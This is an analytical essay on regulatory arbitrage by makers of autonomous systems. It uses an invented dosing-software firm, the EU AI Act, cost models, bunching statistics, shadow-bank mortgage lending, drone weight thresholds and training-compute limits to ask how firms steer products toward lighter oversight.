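# Regulatory arbitrage in the deployment of autonomous systems

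## The question and what would count as an answer

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that lighter rules apply to it while its substance stays much the same. The term comes from finance, and *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Murray, 2026) found little agreement on how much it covers. People now also apply it to systems that act or decide without a person approving each step, known as autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, delivery robots and some medical software. Makers of these systems choose where to operate, which tasks to automate and how to describe the product, and each choice can change which rules apply. Whether they make these choices to get lighter oversight is a factual question that is hard to settle.

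Calder, an invented firm, makes software that reads a patient's blood tests and works out the dose of a blood-thinning drug. Calder can sell the software as an adviser to doctors, where a doctor sees the suggested dose and signs the prescription, or as a replacement for them, where the dose goes straight to the patient's phone. Calder can also choose between two countries. In the strict country, a regulator must examine the replacement version before Calder may sell it (premarket review), but the adviser version needs no review. In the permissive country, Calder may sell either version immediately.

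Place here is the choice between the two countries, though for a maker of delivery robots it may be a choice between neighbouring towns. Task is the share of the work that Calder gives to the machine. Calder might automate repeat doses for stable patients and leave first doses to doctors. Product description is what Calder tells buyers about what the software is for and who should check it. A firm can change the description without changing the task. Calder would do this if it kept the direct link to the patient's phone and only added a line to the manual advising doctors to look over each dose.

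In legal scholarship, Pollman (2019) makes a similar distinction in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, separating jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits legal differences between places, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits differences in how the law treats two products that do much the same thing. Choices of task and of description are both categorical arbitrage.

### Arbitrage, steering and their neighbours

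Steering means choosing a place, task or product description because of the rules attached to it, when the firm would otherwise have chosen differently. The last condition matters most. Suppose, using invented figures, that the adviser version would earn Calder 6 million a year in the strict country and the replacement version 10 million, before the costs of review and of errors. If review costs 5 million a year, the replacement leaves only 5 million, and Calder sells the adviser. Calder would have sold the replacement without the rule, so its choice counts as steering.

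Now suppose that patients harmed by wrong doses would win 5 million a year from Calder whenever no doctor had signed. The replacement would then leave Calder 5 million even without review, so Calder sells the adviser with or without the review rule. There is no steering, yet an outsider sees the same product in the same country. In a mixed case, with damages of 3 million and review at 2 million, neither cost alone would change Calder's decision, but both together would. This is steering, because repealing the review rule would bring the replacement to market, even though liability was the larger cost.

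Steering can happen without arbitrage. If doctors check the doses and correct the wrong ones, Calder's adviser is a different product from its replacement, and the rule has pushed the firm into a different activity. If doctors sign every dose within two seconds, the substance is the same in both versions and only the legal treatment differs. Victor Fleischer, a tax scholar whose 2010 definition Pollman quotes, located arbitrage in this "gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". Identifying arbitrage therefore depends largely on whether the two products are equivalent. Partnoy (2019) notes in *The Law of Two Prices* that when supposedly identical goods sell at different prices, either the goods are not equivalent or equivalent goods are priced differently. The same doubt applies to any two products that regulators treat differently.

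Regulatory entrepreneurship is a business plan that depends on changing the law, not just choosing among existing laws. Barry and Pollman, who coined the term, concede in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2016) that it is a matter of degree, since every company would like favourable laws. Calder would qualify if it launched the replacement in the strict country expecting to get the review rule repealed, and recruited its patients to demand the repeal. It would also qualify if it aimed only for a credible promise that the regulator would not enforce the rule, because Barry and Pollman count that as a change in the law in practice. One firm can pursue both arbitrage and entrepreneurship. In Pollman's account, the ride-hailing company Uber arbitraged employment law but set out to change transport law.

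Calder would be illegally evading the rule if it sold the replacement under the adviser's label and quietly told clinics to switch off the signing step. To comply, it would submit the replacement for review, pay the cost and sell what the regulator had cleared. Some scholars call conduct between the two "avoision". Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply the word to conduct that keeps to the letter of a law, runs against its intent and makes economic sense for the firm. In one of their examples, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to breed crops with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition.

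The boundary between arbitrage and evasion is less firm than these labels suggest. Partnoy argues that scholars should stop calling arbitrage "perfectly legal" and consider whether the people who chose a structure reasonably believed it deserved the favourable treatment.

### Intended use and the human in the loop

A product's legal class often depends on what its maker says it is for and whether a person reviews or acts on its output before it takes effect.

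Regulators rely on intended use (the EU term is "intended purpose") partly because they must often classify a product before anyone has used it. The same dosing software could be a teaching aid, an adviser or an autonomous prescriber, and at that stage the maker's purpose is the best available guide to which it is. This gives the maker some limited power over how its product is classified. The US definition for medical devices, set out in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, refers to the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labeling. Officials may infer that intent from a firm's statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), a law firm note on that year's revision, says that promotional claims are no longer central and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates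 medical devices, may consult any relevant evidence, direct or circumstantial. If Calder called its software an adviser but built it without a screen for doctors, the FDA might still treat it as an autonomous prescriber.

A human in the loop is a person placed between a system's output and its effect, who may or may not exercise real judgment. An assistive system is one whose output a person is expected to review before it is acted on. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives several reasons why the person's presence matters in law. Policymakers who worry about machine errors often respond by requiring a person. Many older laws already assume one. For example, only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so Calder's replacement version might need a doctor even in a country with no rules on software. Regulators may also relax their scrutiny because the person supposedly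 does the checking they would otherwise do.

That last reason makes arbitrage possible. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, provided that the professional can review the basis for the advice. Crootof and colleagues point out that the exemption depends on whether the designer intends a human to be in the loop, not on whether the system needs one to work. EU data protection law places extra duties on significant decisions that are "solely" automated. Under official guidance, a decision with only a token reviewer still falls in that category, though some scholars read "solely" more literally. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview of US bills, found some that prohibit "solely relying" on AI, some that require a human as "final" decisionmaker, and others that call for "meaningful review".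 A doctor who signs off on a system's advice without reading it might meet one of these standards but not another.

How much the person contributes depends on the design. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish three arrangements, which are easy to picture in Calder's case:

- In trivial monitoring, the software proposes one dose and the doctor can only let it through or stop it.
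- In endpoint action, the software offers several doses and the doctor's choice is final.
- In involved interaction, doctor and software pass the problem back and forth, and the doctor's answers shape each further step.

Chiodo and colleagues expect trivial monitoring to be especially prone to fatigue, undue trust in the machine and reluctance to halt a process. They also warn that the arrangements are hard to tell apart in practice, because a system can request input from a person and then not use it. A regulator who is told only that a doctor "reviews" each dose therefore learns little about whether the review affects the dose.

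Adding a person to an automated system does not always bring a legal advantage. Crootof and colleagues cite reports that YouTube automates copyright takedowns partly because human review would raise expectations of a costly legal analysis of each video. Legal incentives can therefore lead to more autonomy as well as less.

### Rival explanations

Suppose an outsider finds that most dosing software on sale is of the adviser kind, and that most of the rest is in permissive countries. Steering would produce this pattern. So would several other causes:

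- The task may be easier. Suggesting a dose that a doctor can correct demands less accuracy than setting one alone, just as driving on wide, dry roads demands less than driving in snow.
- Errors may be cheaper. A firm with an unproven product has reason to start where a mistake costs a little time rather than a life.
- Demand may be stronger. Hospitals may want to keep their doctors in charge, while a region short of doctors may want software that works without them.
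- Liability may be lower. Crootof and colleagues observe that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation is more likely to be held liable than the developer, which gives developers a reason to keep a doctor involved even if no regulator cares.

Liability is also law, but it differs from oversight because courts award damages after harm has occurred, whether or not an official examined the product beforehand. A firm that keeps a doctor in the loop so that the doctor bears the liability is responding to a legal incentive, but it is not seeking lighter review.

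Other factors also affect where companies locate. Technology companies cluster in some of the most expensive American cities even though cheaper and more permissive places are available. Pollman attributes this to the supply of talented workers, the nearness of investors, the value of a place to a company's brand, and where executives prefer to live.

The main difficulty is that legislators often deliberately write light rules for easy, low-stakes tasks. The EU's AI Act does this openly, with duties that increase with the risk a system poses. Products would then cluster in lightly regulated categories even if no maker had read the rules, because low risk would explain both the products and the rules. Counting the products in those categories therefore cannot show whether makers chose them to avoid stricter rules.

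### Four tests

Tax courts have long faced a version of this problem, and judges have developed several tests to tell transactions with a real business purpose from those carried out largely for favourable tax treatment (Borek, Frattarelli and Hart 2014, *Tax Shelters or Efficient Tax Planning*). For autonomous systems, four kinds of evidence are useful, each with a different weakness.

**The same firm under different rules.** If Calder sells the replacement in the permissive country and only the adviser in the strict one, lack of technical ability is a poor explanation, because Calder has already built the replacement. Differences in demand, courts or working conditions could also explain the choice, so the comparison is most convincing between close neighbours that differ in little except the rule.

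One test is whether **behaviour changes when a rule changes** in the same country. If the strict country abolishes review in January and Calder releases the replacement there in March, differences in demand between countries cannot be the reason. But something else may have changed in the same months, such as the accuracy of the software. Legislators may also have changed the rule because the product was ready or because Calder lobbied them, which would reverse the direction of cause. Regulatory entrepreneurship makes that reversal a serious possibility. Firms in similar markets where the rule stayed the same provide a useful check.

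Bunching is an excess of products just on the side of a legal threshold where regulation is lighter. Suppose review applies only to software that serves more than 1,000 patients. An outsider finds 35 products with limits between 900 and 1,000 patients and 5 with limits between 1,000 and 1,100, while every other band of 100 holds about 20. About 15 products appear to have moved below the threshold, since neither technical difficulty nor demand is likely to change so sharply at 1,000. Makers also like round numbers, so it helps to compare the same count in a country without the rule. Bunching is not evidence of motives far from the threshold, and it does not distinguish a product that became smaller from one whose maker reported a smaller figure. The method also needs a numerical scale, so it cannot be used when a rule depends on a category, such as whether a doctor reviews each dose.

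Letters to regulators, internal memoranda and testimony can state a firm's motive, which the other tests only let us infer. They are weaker evidence of what the firm would otherwise have done. Crootof and colleagues quote an account of how Duke University's team worked with regulatory officials to ensure that its sepsis warning system counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. The team plainly cared about the classification, but it may have wanted doctors to review the warnings anyway. Statements can also be self-serving. A firm has reason to exaggerate a rule's effect if it wants the rule repealed, and to deny the effect if it is under investigation.

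A case is strong when tests with different weaknesses give the same result. Missing evidence is harder to interpret. Yew and colleagues (2025) found little documentation of avoision under the AI Act, which they attributed to the law being new, so most of the manoeuvres they describe are hypotheses supported by precedents from other fields.

### Harm and benefit

Whether steering is bad is a separate question from whether it happened. It is harmful when it moves risk to a place where nobody checks. If Calder avoids review by adding a doctor who signs everything, patients lose the regulator's examination and gain nothing in return. Murray sees a broader harm, arguing that as such calculation spreads, society becomes less able to manage risks collectively.

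Steering can also be useful. A firm that starts with repeat doses for stable patients, because the rules are lighter there, makes its early mistakes where a doctor can still correct them. Partnoy adds that when firms spend money to avoid a rule, this shows that the rule is costly to them, though not whether that cost is worth bearing. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, likewise concludes that obtaining inconsistent classifications under different regimes is not necessarily a problem in itself.

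Legislators sometimes intend this steering. A parliament may exempt adviser software from review so that firms will keep doctors involved, and Calder's decision to sell the adviser would then be the result it intended. Whether patients are safer as a result depends on how often the doctors catch a wrong dose.

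## What legal and economic theory predicts

The most developed theory of regulatory arbitrage comes from tax law. In a 2010 Texas Law Review article, Victor Fleischer argued that the law attaches formal labels to transactions, that no set of labels can match the economics of every deal, and that arbitrage exploits the mismatch. In one of his examples, small Roman landowners who faced heavy taxes sold themselves into slavery, because slaves were exempt, and went on farming the same land under a landlord's protection. The emperor Valens outlawed the practice in 368.

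Fleischer treats the government as a third party to every negotiation between a buyer and a seller. The government wrote its rules beforehand and normally cannot change them during the negotiation. If the buyer and seller find a form for their deal that lowers regulatory costs, they split the saving. In tax, that saving comes out of government revenue and creates nothing new. With a safety rule, any loss falls on the people the rule protects, who in Calder's case are patients.

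Regulatory arbitrage usually raises other costs. Legal scholars had generally assumed that lawyers design deals to keep transaction costs low, including the costs of finding a partner, bargaining and checking that the other side performs. Fleischer observed that many sophisticated deals look inefficient by that standard, and attributed this to regulation. A company whose managers would be easiest to supervise if it incorporated in Delaware may choose Bermuda to save tax. The choice is rational as long as the regulatory saving exceeds the extra cost of the worse structure. The same condition can apply to products.

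Fleischer lists five constraints on arbitrage. The first is legal and includes anti-avoidance clauses and tests of a transaction's economic substance. The second is transaction costs. The third and fourth are professional and ethical, since lawyers have reputations and consciences to protect, though Pollman notes that Fleischer concedes these limits may be almost trivial in practice. The fifth is political, since a firm that needs officials to accept an unusual structure must use its influence to win them over. Pollman adds the public's tolerance, or "social license". London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence in 2017, partly because some Uber companies had used software to evade enforcement elsewhere. Uber won a shorter licence in 2018 after it accepted new oversight. As Pollman points out, this constraint works only when people can see what a firm is doing, and few people would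 ever read the manual for Calder's dosing software.

The theory also predicts who will engage in arbitrage. Fleischer expects established companies with strong governance and elite law firms to plan more aggressively than start-ups, which find the added transaction costs harder to manage. He relies on tax and finance research and on interviews with about a dozen lawyers he already knew. He offers the interviews as illustration, not data. His prediction may not fully apply to autonomous systems, because a tax lawyer can often change a deal's form on paper, while a robot maker may have to redesign a machine. If the theory holds, firms should change a product's description more readily than its task, because rewriting a description costs less than re-engineering the product.

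### Three levels of response to the AI Act

Yew and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the EU's AI Act, whose main duties apply to high-risk systems. They sort possible avoidance strategies into three levels by how much of the Act would still apply to the firm afterwards.

On scope, the firm argues that the Act does not apply at all. The Act covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy, and it covers foreign providers when people use the output in the EU. Whether either condition is met becomes open to dispute when a person acts between the system and its effect, particularly a person outside the EU. The drafters anticipated part of this problem, and a recital extends the Act to some foreign firms expressly to prevent circumvention. Courts may also be skeptical of the firm's argument. When Google was sued under an Illinois biometric privacy law, it argued that its conduct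 had occurred on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

Exemptions are the second level. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research and, with exceptions, those released under open-source licences. A firm could claim either exemption while sharing little of value with others. Yew and colleagues note that Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international whaling rules. They also cite US patent defendants who lost after claiming experimental use while pursuing revenue.

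A firm that exploits differences between categories accepts that the Act applies but seeks a category with lighter duties. Education is a high-risk use, so a company that sells a tutoring system takes on more duties than one that sells a general-purpose model and mentions teaching among its many uses. Chrysler earlier did something similar when it designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck and face easier environmental rules.

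This is still conjecture when applied to the AI Act, because Yew and colleagues had little documented conduct under the Act to draw on. The cases of whales, patents and light trucks show that organisations sometimes respond to legal categories, but not how often, because the paper does not count the car makers that met the stricter standard. Penalties and regulators also differ from field to field. No court had yet interpreted the Act, and Yew and colleagues accept that some of the moves they describe might prove implausible once courts do.

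### What compliance costs

Yew and colleagues included only manoeuvres that would be economically rational, so their argument depends partly on the cost of compliance. They report that making some systems comply with the Act may cost up to 400,000 euros, and that the Act may add up to 17% to development costs. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide revenue, so firms have a reason to obey the letter of the law while they look for savings.

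The 17% comes from *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, which Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung published at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, in 2021. The 400,000 euros is harder to trace. Yew and colleagues cite a 2024 conference paper by Florence Koh, Kathrin Grosse and Giovanni Apruzzese on how AI practitioners view the Act, and the EU's 2017 medical devices regulation. The regulation predates the Act by seven years and cannot contain an estimate of its costs, so they probably cited it by mistake.

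The 17% figure dates from when the Act was still a proposal, three years before legislators settled the text. Both figures are upper limits, and a firm that already tests its models and documents its data for commercial reasons would have less to add. The two figures match only when development costs about 2.35 million euros, although Yew and colleagues present one as a restatement of the other. For a system that cost 200,000 euros to develop, 17% is 34,000 euros, less than a tenth of the other figure.

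*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) raises a broader objection to treating rules mainly as a burden. It argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that companies report smoother development under well-designed ones, and that investment flows toward regulated markets. The investment claim is weak evidence on its own, since investors may favour those markets for their wealth. But if approval brings a firm customers or capital, counting only the costs of approval overstates the firm's incentive to avoid it. Compliance spending also excludes the income a firm loses while it waits for permission to sell.

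### Delay and the rewards of approval

Suppose, with new invented figures, that the autonomous version of Calder's software is worth 10 million euros over its life and the assistive version 7 million. The assistive version can go on sale immediately. Compliance for the autonomous version costs 0.4 million, the published ceiling, and each month of delay costs 0.25 million. The autonomous version then yields 9.6 million, minus the cost of delay, plus whatever approval earns.

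| Delay (months) | Compliance cost (€m) | Benefit from approval (€m) | Autonomous version yields (€m) | Assistive version yields (€m) | Calder sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.4 | 0 | 6.6 | 7.0 | Assistive |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0 | 8.1 | 7.0 | Autonomous |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | Either |
| 12 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 | Autonomous |

If review takes a year, Calder sells the assistant. In Fleischer's terms, it gives up 3 million in product value to save 3.4 million in regulatory costs, 3 million of which come from the delay. If review takes six months, the saving falls to 1.9 million, which is less than the lost product value. Selling the assistant is the better choice only if review takes more than 10.4 months.

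If the compliance cost were abolished but the year's delay remained, the two versions would yield the same amount. Cutting the delay from twelve months to ten would do more, even with the compliance cost left in place. It would bring the autonomous version to 7.1 million, enough to change the decision.

The last row adds a benefit of 1 million from approval. Health insurers might pay only for software that a regulator has cleared, or hospitals might trust such software more. Calder then chooses the autonomous version even though it must wait the full year. A government that wants fewer firms to avoid review may therefore achieve more by shortening the wait or making approval more valuable than by cutting fees. But these two measures can conflict, because insurers and hospitals value approval as a sign that somebody has examined the product, and they may trust a very quick review less.

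Compliance costs matter more for small products. If both versions and each month of delay were worth a tenth as much, but compliance still cost 0.4 million, the autonomous version would yield only 0.6 million even with no delay, compared with 0.7 million for the assistant. Delay may also do more damage than a constant monthly loss would, because one more month can be enough for a start-up to run out of money or a rival to take the market.

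### Changing the rule

In the example, Calder takes the review period as given. Regulatory entrepreneurs set out to change such conditions. Barry and Pollman note that companies have long lobbied, but mostly to protect businesses that were already legal and profitable. Google, by contrast, began developing self-driving cars intending to convince states to allow them on their roads. Its search business needed no such change, so Barry and Pollman apply the term to a line of business rather than a whole company.

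These firms often start selling in a legal grey area, grow quickly until a ban would be unpopular, and then call on their users for support. When New York's mayor proposed to limit Uber's growth in 2015, the company added a button to its app that showed customers a 25-minute wait under his plan and directed them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the proposal. But as Pollman recounts, the city council capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles in 2018.

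Barry and Pollman associate this strategy with businesses that are well funded, scalable and highly connected, and many of their examples are start-ups. Fleischer expected start-ups to do less regulatory planning than established firms. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different skills. Good lawyers and tight internal control help a firm restructure a deal, while a popular product helps it win public support for changing a law. By that reasoning, a driverless taxi service has a better chance of rallying its customers than the maker of a hospital dosing program, because few patients would know the program by name.

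Firms can also influence future law through technical work. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) build on legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. Wu mainly described lobbying as the way to change law. Yew and Judge add safety evaluations, open-source releases and methods for aligning AI systems, which they think can direct officials toward voluntary standards. In 2024, for example, the AI company Anthropic responded to a California bill by saying that the science of evaluation was too young for very prescriptive legislation. Yew and Judge do not argue that such techniques fail to protect anyone. A firm's argument may also be correct even if the firm makes it because it suits its business.

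### How governments respond

In Fleischer's account, the government cannot normally react during a deal. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game in which the government can respond to what companies do. The government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and regulators either tolerate evasion or tighten enforcement, for instance by extending the law to conduct abroad. Finally, companies may leave the market. The game can end with no regulation, products adapted to local rules, partial evasion or withdrawal. Lancieri and colleagues expect companies to comply when evasion would cost more than compliance, or when they fear that evasion would provoke stricter rules. Their example of withdrawal is Google and Meta leaving China, where both would have had to follow censorship laws.

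Governments compete for investment, and companies can play them against each other or capture a regulator, as Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies did with Ireland's privacy authority. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025), their journal article, describes a trade-off in which differences between national rules allow arbitrage, but rules that diverge too far divide the market and raise everyone's costs. Countries with similar interests may therefore harmonise their rules among themselves. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to insist on independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate only where the benefits are clear.

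The model is not quantitative, so it identifies possible outcomes but not how common each will be. Lancieri and colleagues read an executive order of January 2025 and a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as signs that the United States was trying to attract companies with lighter rules, but Abiri records that Congress did not enact the ban.

### The Brussels effect

An opposing prediction is that companies that want access to a large market will adopt its strict rules everywhere. This is the "Brussels effect", named after the seat of the EU's main institutions. It depends on whether maintaining a second, less strict version of a product costs more than it saves. If Calder could save 0.2 million euros a year by leaving EU safeguards out of the software it sells elsewhere, but a second version cost 0.3 million a year to maintain, it would sell the EU version to everyone. Lancieri and colleagues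 give the example of Apple, which moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

They doubt that the AI Act will have the same influence, at least in the short to medium term, because governments now treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. They also note that some companies, including Meta and Apple, have postponed or skipped European releases of their newest AI models and blamed unclear law. A delay is weaker evidence for their view than a refusal, since a company that launches late may still end up with one product for all its markets. The AI Act's influence probably depends largely on what each rule requires. A software company can switch off a feature in one country at little cost, but training a separate model for each country would be expensive.

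The Brussels effect can also make steering hard to detect. Suppose Calder builds only the assistive version because of EU review, and sales elsewhere would not cover the cost of developing the autonomous one. Calder would then sell the assistive version in permissive countries too. Someone comparing its products across countries would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the EU rule had no effect.

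### Threats to relocate

Companies also tell legislators that strict rules will drive them away. Abiri cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU if the regulations there proved too onerous. ChatGPT was still available in the EU after the AI Act came into force in August 2024. Abiri discusses such statements alongside a wider argument, made by both companies and governments, that a country must drop safeguards to win a race for AI. In its 2025 submission to the US government, Google said that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

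Some firms do move, particularly when they have little to relocate. Pollman recounts that the founders of Kazaa, a music-sharing program, faced litigation in the Netherlands and sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. Before a stricter EU privacy law took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that its US headquarters, rather than its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Such moves help less against the AI Act, which applies when people use a system's output in the EU, wherever the provider is based. To be sure of avoiding the Act, a firm would have to give up its EU customers.

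For Calder, facing a year's delay, leaving would mean losing the 7 million euros it can earn from the assistant. A threat to leave would be a bluff, but if it persuaded officials to cut the review to six months, Calder could earn 8.1 million from the autonomous version, 1.1 million more than from the assistant. Legislators therefore learn little from the threat alone, since a firm with no intention of leaving has reason to make it. A closed office or a cancelled launch is better evidence because it costs the firm money, though weak demand could explain either.

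## Statistical evidence from regulatory thresholds

Some rules apply from a threshold, such as a drone's weight or the amount of computing used to train an AI model. Researchers can look for products bunching at the threshold and, if legislators later move it, check whether product designs change to match. Redesigning a product costs its maker money, unlike threatening to leave.

### Measuring the response to a line

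Economists developed bunching methods largely on tax returns. In 2010 Emmanuel Saez examined whether American taxpayers' reported incomes clustered at points where their tax rate changed. He found clear bunching at one such point in a tax credit for low earners, but only among the self-employed, who have more freedom in what they report.

The calculation compares the products on sale with an estimate of what makers would have sold without the rule. In this invented example, owners must register any drone that weighs 250 grams or more.

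| Weight (grams) | Models on sale | Expected without the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210–219 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 220–229 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 230–239 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 240–249 | 35 | 18 | +17 |
| 250–259 | 4 | 16 | −12 |
| 260–269 | 9 | 14 | −5 |
| 270–279 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 280–289 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The researcher excludes the three bands from 240 to 269 grams, where the rule may have distorted the counts. In the other bands, the number of models falls by two from one band to the next, and the researcher extends this trend to estimate the expected counts in the excluded bands. The band just below the registration threshold has 17 more models than expected, and the two bands above it have 17 fewer in total. The equal numbers suggest that manufacturers made 17 models lighter to avoid registration. If 25 models had been missing above the threshold, about eight of them would probably never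 have reached the market. The shortage ends at 270 grams, so manufacturers seem willing to trim no more than about 20 grams.

The result depends on which bands the researcher excludes and on the shape of the trend. The method also gives every model equal weight, although one may sell a few hundred units and another a million.

Before-and-after comparisons need a rule that changes. Suppose one country lowers a regulatory threshold from 200 grams to 100, and drones between those weights fall from 30% of new models to 10%. In a neighbouring country that keeps the 200-gram threshold, the same share falls from 30% to 25%, perhaps because buyers want better cameras. The neighbour's 5-point fall is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the rule change is the remaining 15 points. This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that the share would have changed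 by the same amount in both countries if the rule had stayed the same. If makers design one drone for both markets, the rule change also affects the neighbour, and the 15-point estimate is too low.

### A yardstick from mortgage lending

American mortgage lending is probably the best-measured case outside AI. Shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits and face lighter rules than ordinary banks, nearly doubled their share of new mortgages between 2007 and 2015. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru, Journal of Financial Economics, 2018) tries to separate the effect of regulation on this growth from that of technology.

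The four economists used federal records of mortgage applications and tracked four burdens on banks that grew after the financial crisis. Regulators required banks to hold more capital and made it costlier for them to keep the right to collect payments on loans. Banks also faced lawsuits over earlier lending, and some came under a stricter supervisor when the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision. Counties differed in how exposed their local banks were to these burdens. Banks cut lending more in the more exposed counties, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. Better software alone would not easily explain that pattern, since online lenders could reach borrowers in every county.

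The county comparisons showed the direction of the effect but not how much of the total growth it explained, so the economists built a model of lenders competing for borrowers. In the model, regulation accounted for about 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30%. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other shadow banks, which suggests borrowers were paying for convenience.

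The split is less certain than the county results. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*, a summary of the May 2017 draft, attributed up to 55% of the growth to regulation and 35% to technology, so each figure changed by about five points in revision. It also noted that online lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that support much of the mortgage market. Without that support, stricter bank rules might have reduced lending instead of moving it out of banks. In a later paper, first titled *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that disruptions in the market where lenders sell their loans affected lending significantly more than changes in capital requirements did.

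The 60% figure measures how much activity moved to lightly regulated firms, not how many firms rearranged themselves to qualify for lighter rules. When a bank stopped lending in a county and an online lender took over its customers, both may have been making ordinary business decisions.

### Drones at 249, 199 and 99 grams

Small drones offer more direct evidence of redesign. On 30 October 2019 the Chinese manufacturer DJI announced the Mavic Mini, a camera drone that weighed 249 grams. US owners had to register drones heavier than 0.55 pounds, or about 250 grams. DJI noted in its press release, *Take To The Skies With Mavic Mini* (2019), that this weight "in many areas exempts it from regulations" on heavier drones. DJI also called this the safest category of drone, and safety is a plausible rival explanation for the weight, since a lighter drone does less damage when it falls.

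The Japanese version of the Mavic Mini makes safety a weaker explanation for the drone's weight. Japan's main drone rules then began at 200 grams, and the Japanese model weighed 199. The Drone Girl (2019), a drone news site, asked why DJI would make this model if it regarded 249 grams as safe enough. According to South China Morning Post's *Why is the lightest Mavic Mini only available in Japan?*, the two models were the same size, but the Japanese one had a smaller battery and flew for 18 minutes instead of 30. A DJI representative told the newspaper that the company had created the Japanese model specifically to fit regulations.

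DJI gave up 40% of the flight time to make the lighter model 50 grams lighter, and its stated reason is consistent with that design. Technical difficulty cannot explain the lighter model, because DJI already sold the better one. Lower cost is also unlikely, since a smaller battery would hardly justify a separate product for one country. Japanese buyers may prefer small drones, but the lighter model was no smaller.

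DroneDJ reported that drones under 200 grams were exempt from most of Japan's flight rules unless they flew above 150 metres. DJI promised Japanese buyers on its website that they could fly "immediately without any registration", according to The Drone Girl. Japan did not generally require drones to be registered at the time, so the real advantage was the exemption from the flight rules.

Japan then made drone registration compulsory and narrowed the exemption from drones under 200 grams to those under 100. Both changes took effect on 20 June 2022, according to the transport ministry's *Handbook for Unmanned Aircraft Registration* (MLIT, 2022). The ministry's reason was that some drones under 200 grams could now fly stably outdoors. Drones of that weight were mostly indoor toys when Japan wrote the earlier rules. DroneXL (2020) called the plan bad news for DJI, but the handbook does not mention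 the company, so it is unclear whether DJI's 199-gram model helped to prompt the change.

DJI did not make its Mini series lighter to stay under the lowered threshold. The Japanese news site DRONE.jp later described a Mini 2 SE for the Japanese market that weighed just under 249 grams and flew for 31 minutes. A December 2022 list published by MLIT appears to show the same shift to heavier drones, with the Mavic Mini and Mini 2 at 199 grams and the newer Mini 3 Pro at 299. In its review of the Mini 3 Pro, DRONE.jp explained that the standard battery kept the drone at 249 grams to suit the United States and other countries. It recommended the heavier battery, which allowed 47 minutes of flight, to Japanese buyers, who would have to follow the rules with either battery.

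Another company, Zero Zero Robotics, did reduce a drone's weight to get under the new limit. Its HOVERAir X1 is a camera drone that takes off from the user's palm and follows them without a remote control. The original weighed 125 grams, which would have been light enough under Japan's old rule, and the company cut it to 99 grams to fit the new one, according to DRONE.jp's *ZeroZero、重量99gの超軽量カメラドローン「HOVERAir X1 Smart」を日本で発売* (2024). Both companies' choices fit the logic of bunching, since Zero Zero had to remove 26 grams, while DJI would have had to halve the weight of a drone it had already stripped down. Registration costs only 900 to 2,400 yen for a first drone, so the exemption probably appealed more because it avoided the flight rules and the duty to carry a device that broadcasts the drone's identity.

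A drone's actual weight can also differ from its advertised weight. DJI listed its 2025 Mini 5 Pro at 249.9 grams, plus or minus 4 grams, so some units could exceed 250 grams (DroneDJ, 2025). A bunching study that relied on advertised weights would count every unit as below the threshold.

The drone cases are strong evidence that makers design products to fit a threshold, but not that they reduce or increase autonomy to escape oversight, because the rules concerned weight. Zero Zero kept the automatic flight modes when it made its drone lighter. The same caution applies to US state laws that limit the weight of sidewalk delivery robots. Bunching is little help in directly measuring how makers adjust autonomy in response to rules, because rules on autonomy usually use categories rather than numbers.

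### Training compute below 10^26 operations

A product can also fall below a regulatory threshold for reasons unrelated to the threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which place safety duties on developers of the largest models, both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

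Avoidance would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary progress in algorithms. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, and every developer has reason to want them because computing is expensive. If they cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year (a hypothetical rate), a model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations this year would need 10^26 next year and about 3.3 × 10^25 the year after, falling below the legal threshold even if no developer intended it.

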